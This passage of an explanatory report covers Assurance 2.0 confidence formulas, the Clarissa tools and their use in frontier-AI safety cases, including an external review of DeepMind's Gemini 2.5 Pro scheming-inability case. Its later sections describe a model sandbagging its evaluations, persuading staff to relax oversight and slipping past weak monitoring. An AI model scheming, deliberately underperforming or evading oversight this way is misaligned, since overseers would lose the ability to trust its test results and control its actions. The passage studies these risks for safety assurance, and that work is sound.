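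In one counterexample, a system is safe if its developers have dealt with two hazards and the list of hazards is complete. When confidence that the list is complete drops from 85% to 0.01%, calculated confidence in safety falls only from 89.5% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby suspect that such methods fail because they combine judging whether an argument is sound with measuring how strong it is. In Assurance 2.0, people first judge soundness without using probabilities, then calculate confidence only for cases they judge sound, so a case with almost no confidence in its hazard list would be excluded before the calculation.

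Bloomfield and Rushby first proposed two rules of their own, which had different problems. The product rule multiplies the confidences of the subclaims, while the more cautious sum-of-doubts rule adds up their probabilistic doubts (one minus confidence) and treats the total as the doubt in the parent claim. Both rules give large arguments low confidence. With 20 subclaims at 95% each, the product is 36% and the sum of doubts leaves no confidence at all. Neither rule accounts for how the argument is organised, and deleting a branch with its evidence raises the calculated confidence. In August 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby added a note to their 2024 paper saying that they no longer recommend either rule for general use.

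### Choosing a formula by the reason for the division

The December 2025 method still calculates confidence separately from soundness but replaces the single rule with several. Bloomfield and Rushby define a concern as a possible situation in which the parent claim is false. Each subclaim eliminates some concerns, and confidence in the parent claim depends on how much the subclaims eliminate together, which in turn depends on why the author divided the claim.

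*Diverse* subclaims support the same parent in different ways. Suppose testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and static analysis gives 90%. If the two methods miss things independently, the remaining doubt is what both miss, 5% × 10% = 0.5%, so confidence in the parent is 99.5%. The assessor then multiplies this by confidence in the side-claim that the methods are diverse and sufficient. If that is 90%, the result is about 89.5%.

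*Partitioned* subclaims each deal with a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard. The assessor averages the confidence in each subclaim, weighted by its share of the risk. In the report's example, one hazard alone accounts for 60% of the risk, another alone accounts for 30%, and everything else, including both together, accounts for 10%. If confidence in these parts is 90%, 95% and 80% respectively, the weighted average is 90.5%. Multiplying this by 99% confidence in the side-claim that the parts are separate and complete gives 89.6%.

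When one subclaim eliminates only concerns that another already eliminates, it is *contained* in the other and adds nothing, so the parent gets the higher of the two confidences. The only use Bloomfield and Rushby see for this arrangement is to provide a cautious figure when a team can't defend the assumption of independence.

*Cumulative* subclaims each depend on the ones before. For example, somebody must detect a failure before they can take the failing system offline. The assessor multiplies the confidence in the first subclaim by the confidence in the second given the first, and so on. The old product rule is correct here if the estimates are conditional in this way.

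The report compares the formulas on three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| Formula | Calculation | Confidence in the parent |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts (old rule) | 1 − (0.1 + 0.15 + 0.2) | 0.55 |
| Product (old rule) | 0.9 × 0.85 × 0.8 | 0.612 |
| Cumulative, with conditional values 0.89 and 0.95 | 0.9 × 0.89 × 0.95 | 0.761 |
| Partitioned, equal weights | (0.9 + 0.85 + 0.8) / 3 | 0.85 |
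| Partitioned, weights 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.85 + 0.2 × 0.8 | 0.865 |
| Contained | highest of the three | 0.9 |
| Diverse | 1 − 0.1 × 0.15 × 0.2 | 0.997 |

(In the weighted row, the report prints 0.8 and 0.85 in swapped order, which would give 0.86. The order above gives the report's answer.)

The doubt in the parent claim ranges from 45% down to 0.3%, a factor of 150, with almost the same inputs. An assessor who picks the wrong formula can therefore make a much bigger mistake than one who misjudges a subclaim by a few points.

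### Testing the reply to Graydon and Holloway

Bloomfield and Rushby say that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples do not affect the new method. Their answer to the hazard list counterexample is good even without the soundness check, because the method multiplies by the confidence in the side-claim. The resulting confidence is 76.5% when confidence in the list is 85%, and 0.009% when it is 0.01%.

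Another counterexample that Bloomfield and Rushby retell has many strong subclaims and one very weak one. For example, if 19 subclaims have 95% confidence and one has 5%, the equal-weight average is 90.5%, so the weak subclaim has little effect on the result. Bloomfield and Rushby reply that nobody would have judged such a subclaim true, so the case would have failed the soundness check.

This works for a subclaim at 5%, but reviewers might well accept one at 80%. If the other 19 subclaims are at 99%, the average is 98%. But if the parent claim is that the developers have dealt with all 20 hazards, it can't be more probable than any one of its subclaims, so confidence should be 80% at most. The average is correct for other kinds of claim, for example that the system will come safely through the next hazardous event, where each event involves just one hazard and each hazard is weighted by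 its share of such events. The report defines confidence as the probability that a claim is true, but it recommends averaging for hazards and components without distinguishing between these kinds of claim. Bloomfield and Rushby do point out that readers can spot a weaker subclaim from the individual numbers, but a reader who sees only the figure for the top claim would miss it.

A further objection is that the result depends on how finely the author divides a claim. Two subclaims at 95% and 50% average 72.5%. If the author splits the first into ten smaller subclaims, each still at 95%, the average of all 11 rises to 90.9%, although nobody has learned anything new. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived. They argue that real partitions follow natural divisions, and that a tenth of a test campaign would give less confidence than the whole.

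The second argument doesn't solve the problem, because the average would stay at 72.5% only if each of the ten pieces happened to come out at about 75%. Their own weighted formula gives a better answer. The first subclaim originally had half the weight, so its ten pieces should have a twentieth each:

10 × 0.05 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.725.

The split does not change the score if the original weights are kept. The problem is giving every subclaim equal weight regardless of how much risk it covers. But someone has to choose the weights, and a team that underestimates the risk from an awkward hazard will also raise its own score.

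### What the numbers depend on

The soundness check has no numerical threshold, so its result depends heavily on how strict reviewers are. Bloomfield and Rushby are not always strict themselves. To illustrate cumulative subclaims, they recalculate an example from *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* in which the first subclaim has a confidence of 48%. Reviewers could hardly have judged that subclaim true, so under the method's rule Bloomfield and Rushby should not have started the calculation.

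Independence matters most in the diversity formula. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that two subclaims with 49% confidence each give 74% if they are independent, but that the true figure could be anywhere from 49% to 98%. They think there is less room for error when confidence is high. That is true of confidence, but the remaining doubt can still be wrong by a factor of ten. If testing gives 95% confidence and static analysis gives 90%, the combined doubt is 0.5% if they are independent and 5% if static analysis catches nothing that testing missed. A shared mistake, such as running both on the wrong version of the code, could have that effect.

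A tenfold difference in doubt can matter a great deal. The report suggests estimating overall risk by allowing for the chance that the assurance argument is wrong:

risk = confidence × (risk if the argument is right) + doubt × (risk if it is wrong).

Suppose the two risks are one in a million and one in a hundred. With a doubt of 0.5%, the overall risk is about 5 in 100,000, and with a doubt of 5% it is about 5 in 10,000. In both cases, nearly all of the risk comes from the doubt. For complicated dependencies, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a Bayesian network, but they concede in the manifesto that people can seldom supply all the conditional probabilities it needs.

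The treatment of side-claims can also make confidence too low. In the diversity example, a 90% side-claim reduced confidence to 89.5%, below the 95% from testing alone. Adding a second method shouldn't lower confidence, although Bloomfield and Rushby take this result to mean that diversity adds little when the side-claim is doubtful. Multiplying by confidence in the side-claim gives the parent claim no credit if the side-claim is false, so the 89.5% is best read as a lower bound. If the side-claim concerns only independence, testing would still provide 95% confidence when the side-claim is false, and the combined figure would be 0.9 × 99.5% + 0.1 × 95%, or about 99%.

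Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, also object to treating side-claims like subclaims. In their view, if the side-claim is false or uncertain, nobody can tell if the parent follows, so the parent should be uncertain whatever the subclaims show. Their more general complaint is that a probability doesn't show how anyone arrived at it, and that combining several probabilities obscures how good the knowledge behind each one was. They would have assessors call a claim true or false only on strong knowledge, with clear evidence from trusted sources and methods, and otherwise call it uncertain unless they can safely treat it as an assumption. Their complaint about probabilities applies equally to the December 2025 method, which appeared after they wrote. Their alternative provides no way to compare two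 sound cases, and they had not yet tested it on a real case.

A middle course is to keep more than one number. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) carries belief, disbelief and uncertainty up the argument separately. This distinguishes a claim with strong evidence for and against it from one with no evidence, whereas an assessor using a single probability might give both 50%. Bloomfield and Rushby consider such methods a poor fit for Assurance 2.0, because a team should have treated any evidence against a claim as a defeater and resolved it before the calculation starts.

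Graydon and Holloway also complained that proposers usually present one example with a plausible answer. They argued that only controlled experiments or historical studies could show that a method gives trustworthy results. The December 2025 report addresses their counterexamples but includes no such study. It offers the numbers only as a supplement to the judgement of soundness, for comparing arguments and deciding where more effort would help. Practitioners may need persuading that the numbers are useful even for these purposes. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recounts interviews with 19 practitioners, only one of whom had anything positive to say about quantitative methods.

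## The Clarissa tools and the cases built with the method

Applying these rules and formulas by hand to a case with hundreds of claims would be slow and error-prone, so the Clarissa software does the routine part. DARPA, the research agency of the US Department of Defense, funded Clarissa under a program called Automated Rapid Certification of Software (ARCOS). *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (Murugesan, Wong and colleagues, 2024) explains that the evidence for certifying a complex system is often so extensive and unstructured that people struggle to compile and review it. ARCOS explored how far software could help generate and evaluate assurance cases.

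The aerospace company Honeywell, Adelard (now part of NCC Group), SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas built Clarissa. It extends ASCE, Adelard's editor for assurance cases, and Adelard supplies the two together as Clarissa/ASCE.

### What the software takes in and returns

An author enters the claims, argument steps, evidence and defeaters as a diagram with explanatory text. The software helps check that the argument is valid and keeps track of defeaters and residual doubts, but it may not apply all of the three-valued rules. In May 2024, Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby wrote that it could not yet reason with refuted claims. Bloomfield and Rushby's web page about the tools, updated in 2026, lists logical assessment and defeaters among the functions but does not mention refuted claims. A team that plans to rely on exact defeaters should therefore test the software on a small example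 first.

The assessor enters probabilities for the claims that rest directly on evidence, and a plugin calculates confidence in the other claims. It colours each claim by its confidence, so weak areas stand out, and lets the assessor override a result. But the plugin described in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* uses the sum-of-doubts rule, which Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend for general use.

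Clarissa can also draft parts of a case from theories, which are arguments that specialists write once and many cases can cite. For example, a theory of static analysis could set out what a clean report from an analyser shows about a program X, and what evidence a team must supply before relying on that report. To use the theory, a team replaces X with a real program and supplies the evidence.

A research tool called the Synthesis Assistant builds candidate arguments automatically, according to Bloomfield's 2024 slides, *Assurance 2.0 and Clarisssa tool chain*. The user supplies a top claim, a description of the system's structure, the relevant theories, the available evidence and possible defeaters. The tool can generate every case that meets a given constraint, so the user can choose the cheapest or the easiest to follow, and it can identify evidence that no argument uses. Reviewers can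 then spend more of their time on the theories and on whether they apply to this system, which matters because a mistake in a theory would affect every case that used it.

### Checking what the claims mean

A structural check does not cover what the claims mean. Murugesan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a case that a teenager's father has to judge. Its top claim is that Tim, a college student, is a safe driver who can take the teenager to a football game. One subclaim is that Tim has never had an accident, but a testimonial given as evidence of his good driving mentions a minor accident. His licence might also be from a different state, and the case omits the condition of his car.

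To find such problems automatically, Clarissa needs claims in a form a program can reason about. Each claim becomes a statement that some object has some property in some environment. For example, "ArduCopter software is fit for purpose in its intended environment" splits easily into these three parts. ArduCopter is open-source software for flying drones, and the team built a case for it as a test. Authors can enter the parts themselves or have a language model extract them.

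Murugesan and colleagues called the language model's help "limited" in 2024. In May of that year, Bloomfield reported an accuracy of about 96% in translating a collection of anonymised claims from real cases. Errors were likely when a claim was too generic to interpret without more context. At that rate, a case with 200 claims would contain about eight wrong translations, so somebody still has to check the translations. The 96% figure is more than two years old, and current language models may well do better.

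The software then turns the whole case into a logic program. Evidence becomes facts, argument steps become rules, and the top claim becomes a query. A reasoner called s(CASP) works backwards from the query, looking for rules and facts that would establish it. If it succeeds, it returns the chain of reasoning. If it fails, the user can run the negated query to find out why, for example because of an unresolved defeater. The team defined six properties to check:

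| Property | What s(CASP) looks for |
|---|---|
| Indefeasible justification | A derivation of the top claim with no unresolved defeaters |
| Correct use of theories | The properties and evidence that each theory requires, for the right types of object |
| Consistency | Claims that conflict, such as "has no vulnerabilities" and "has residual security risks" |
| Adequacy | All the properties that a given claim needs in its support |
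| Completeness | The same property for every object of a type, such as a finished process for every assessment |
| Compatible theories | Theories that do not belong together, such as ones for different levels of software criticality |

The completeness check showed that the ArduCopter case did not establish that the security assessment was finished. A reviewer could easily miss such a gap in a large diagram.

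However, people have to write most of the rules. The program would detect that Tim's case omits his car only if somebody had written a rule that safe driving requires a sound car. Completeness also has a narrower meaning here than in a side-claim about hazards, because the program can check that the case deals with every hazard on the author's list, but not whether the list itself is complete. Similarly, the indefeasibility check covers only the recorded defeaters.

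Murugesan and colleagues report positive feedback from people who wrote and evaluated cases in avionics and nuclear projects. This feedback is encouraging, but a count of the errors that the checks found and reviewers missed would be better evidence.

### Language models and the search for defeaters

A language model might help search for defeaters, since it can suggest objections that nobody has written a rule for. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* recommends such searches as one aid for a team's internal challenge sessions, which come before review by others in the organisation and then by outsiders. *Defeater Cards* notes that most work on finding defeaters, including work that combines language models with human judgement, has concentrated on the first version of a case. Defeaters also turn up later, during audits or when the system changes.

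The cards document defeaters, whoever or whatever finds them. Gohar and colleagues at Iowa State University reviewed 46 papers and derived 16 criteria for good documentation. The resulting template covers what the defeater challenges, why it matters, who or what found it, when and where it applies, and how the team will deal with it. In one example, a drone's assurance case included the assumption that combining several sensors would make obstacle detection more reliable. The card records that combining badly calibrated sensors can amplify their errors.

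That detail would be useful for defeaters from a language model, because a model can produce plausible objections faster than a team can investigate them. Gohar and colleagues found several defeaters in the literature that amounted to "Unless it doesn't work". They tried the cards on two systems, a drone and a molecular program for uses such as drug delivery, but have not yet run a user study.

### The Hardens case study

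Bloomfield's team originally derived the blocks from 11 earlier pieces of work, on subjects including medical devices, weapons and an electronic voting machine. The slides describe a case study of Assurance 2.0 and its tools in the nuclear industry. The case study concerns Hardens, a demonstration of a digital reactor trip system, which shuts a reactor down when something goes wrong. Its developers built it using formal methods, meaning mathematical models and proofs.

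The team had to reconstruct the developers' reasoning after the fact, which Bloomfield says is always hard. Some of the usual evidence did not exist, but there were instructions for generating it, and the team assumed that somebody could follow them. The team found that ten generic theories, with some specific additions, could explain the core of the case. One theory split the requirements into functional and non-functional ones, and another listed the types of independence that a nuclear standard requires.

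Some defeaters concerned places where the developers had translated one model into another without a formal proof that the two matched. Others concerned handwritten code, such as the user interface, or how the design met the independence requirements. Bloomfield adds that some of these doubts might come from the team's own misunderstanding or from the limited scope of the study.

The study left out confirmation measures, the calculation of confidence and the export to a logic program, so it tested the structure of Assurance 2.0 but not its numerical or semantic parts. Its purpose was to help the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission understand this kind of case, not to decide whether Hardens would be acceptable in a real reactor. As of May 2024, a follow-on project was developing an assurance-case approach to the commission's licensing reviews of digital safety systems, with Hardens as its running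 example.

### Estimating confidence in a cyber-misuse case

The method has since reached frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. For *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Steve Barrett and colleagues at Arcadia Impact's AI Governance Taskforce took an existing template for arguing that a model could not give cyberattackers meaningful help. They expanded one part of it, a claim that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This claim has three subclaims:

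1. Monitoring detects the attack within one day.
2. The developer revises the safety case within five more days.
3. The developer takes the model offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

A side-claim adds that these steps follow one another without delay.

Claims like these need probabilities, and human experts often disagree about them, so Barrett's team simulated a panel of 50 experts with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. They gave the experts 40 different roles, such as economist or policy analyst. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates over several rounds and see a summary of everyone's answers between rounds. The process stopped once the standard deviation fell below 10 percentage points, or after five rounds. The final figure was an average weighted toward experts whose answers had stayed steady.

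The team tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus about events after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched how often the events happened more closely than the human forecasters' did, even though the humans sometimes had more than six months' extra information. But the panel gave less extreme probabilities, and a forecaster who hedges can be well calibrated without being very informative.

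Barrett's team then asked the panel how likely it was that each of the template's eight defeaters would be sustained. Seven answers fell between 62% and 73%, while the defeater that models might scheme and bypass fine-tuning got 19%. The standard deviations over ten runs were only 4 to 7 points, which the team counts in the method's favour. But every expert was the same model with a different job title, so their agreement is weak evidence that they are right. It also seems suspicious that doubts as different as undisclosed attacks and biased evaluators received almost the same probability.

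The team did not use the panel for its worked example of confidence. It made up inputs that gave 48% for detection, 81% for revision and 56% for removal. The sum of doubts is 52% + 19% + 44% = 115%, which leaves no confidence in the seven-day claim. Bloomfield and Rushby later treated the three subclaims as cumulative, which gives:

0.48 × 0.81 × 0.56 = 0.218, or 21.8%.

This leaves out the side-claim, which Barrett's team gave 80%. Including it lowers the result to about 17%. To reach 95% by multiplication, each of the seven inputs to this small fragment would have to be about 99.3%. The team doubts that anyone could justify such figures for claims about what a company will do.

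Barrett's team also proposed an order for investigating defeaters. Those that threaten the logic of the argument come first, followed by those that would force the widest changes if sustained. The team ranks the rest by a score:

(probability of being sustained + gain in confidence if refuted) / effort.

Each term can have its own weight. In the example, one defeater is that new attacks have gone undetected for weeks, and another is that managers under pressure may not follow the shutdown procedure. With invented values and equal weights, the first scores (0.75 + 0.08) / 0.6 = 1.38 and the second (0.65 + 0.03) / 0.8 = 0.85, so the team would look at detection first.

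Because the first two terms are added, a defeater as likely and as easy to investigate as the first, but with no effect on confidence, would score 1.25 and still rank above the second. Barrett's team warns that the choice of weights matters a great deal and recommends testing how sensitive the ranking is to them.

The example also exposed a problem with residual doubts. The template relies on monitoring because nobody can test a model for unknown kinds of attack. But if the team accepts a doubt about the monitoring, Assurance 2.0 requires it to assess the risk, which means estimating the harm from those unknown attacks. Barrett's team suggests emphasizing resilience more, so that less depends on foreseeing each attack.

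### The review of Google DeepMind's case

A second Arcadia Impact project used Assurance 2.0 to review a case that someone else had written. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examined Google DeepMind's published argument that its 2025 model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by covertly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. DeepMind argued that a model would need both stealth at the level of the best humans and situational awareness, meaning an understanding of what it is and where it is running, to do this. It argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these abilities because it had done poorly on tests of related tasks.

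Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months. They kept DeepMind's argument tree and attached defeaters to its claims. They also modelled the system the case ought to cover and wrote three countercases.

The first problem was the top claim, that the model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". The argument, however, covers only harm through scheming. DeepMind did not define severe harm in the case, so the reviewers chose their own threshold of losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They also could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant DeepMind alone or all of Google, which has some 185,000 employees.

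Further down, the argument had no side-claims, and evidence supported claims directly with no explanation of why it was relevant. The reviewers also objected to the claim that lacking just one of the two abilities, stealth or situational awareness, would be enough. A model that lacked only situational awareness might find what it needs to know in its prompt, and one that lacked only stealth might persuade staff to relax their oversight. They therefore recommended that DeepMind show that the model lacks both.

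Their system model had 11 components, including memory, access to tools, safety monitors and human reviewers. DeepMind's tests covered only one, the language model. The reviewers concluded that the results moderately supported the claim that the model does badly on these tasks, but only weakly supported the claim that it would lack the abilities in real use. They did not calculate confidence, because the case had not passed the soundness check.

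DeepMind also assumed that people under normal oversight cannot cause severe harm, so a model under similar oversight would need exceptional stealth to do so. The reviewers offered two counterexamples. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, and in 2012 a bad software deployment cost the trading firm Knight Capital more than $460 million in 45 minutes. Knight Capital's loss falls short of the reviewers' own $1 billion threshold. The CrowdStrike crash is a better example because it shows how much damage a single change can do once it gets past ordinary controls, though it was an accident.

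In the countercases, the reviewers argued that DeepMind relied too heavily on its tests, on human oversight and on evidence about the model, and gave no evidence about the organisation and processes behind it. The countercase about the tests included the possibility that the model had deliberately underperformed. DeepMind had already acknowledged several of these weaknesses. The reviewers could not establish whether DeepMind had used the case to decide on deployment or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment.

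The reviewers credit the structured method with revealing important concerns. But each of them had read the case and written down initial doubts before the structured review began, and those notes already contained many of the later findings. Reviewers with more experience in AI and safety assurance noticed more problems. The reviewers had studied Assurance 2.0 the week before, so their first reading doesn't show what they would have found without it. They also left a few of their initial doubts undeveloped in the structured review, including the point that a model needs no stealth if nobody is monitoring it effectively.

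A fair test would have similar reviewers assess the same case with and without the method, or have two teams build cases for the same system, only one of them using the method. Neither of the Arcadia Impact projects compared the method with ordinary assurance cases in this way, and neither did the ArduCopter or Hardens work.

### Bloomfield and Rushby's view of AI systems

Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that anyone can assure an AI model directly to the standard that critical systems need. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024, revised 2025), they argue that conventional assurance depends on a near-complete understanding of how critical components behave, which they consider infeasible for components based on AI and machine learning. The DeepMind reviewers cite the same paper when they argue that testing a model from the outside alone cannot justify a high-stakes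 deployment.

Bloomfield and Rushby propose depending on the AI as little as possible. Designers would surround it with simpler systems that guard against its failures, and assure at least some of those guards by conventional means. This is easiest when a guard can detect danger without using AI. A guard on a self-driving car has to detect other vehicles, which usually also takes machine learning. Bloomfield and Rushby therefore accept that designers will also need ways to make the AI itself more trustworthy.

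In DeepMind's case, the guard is mostly human oversight. Under Bloomfield and Rushby's approach, that oversight would need its own assurance argument, but the reviewers found that DeepMind had not specified who would check the model's work or who could stop it.
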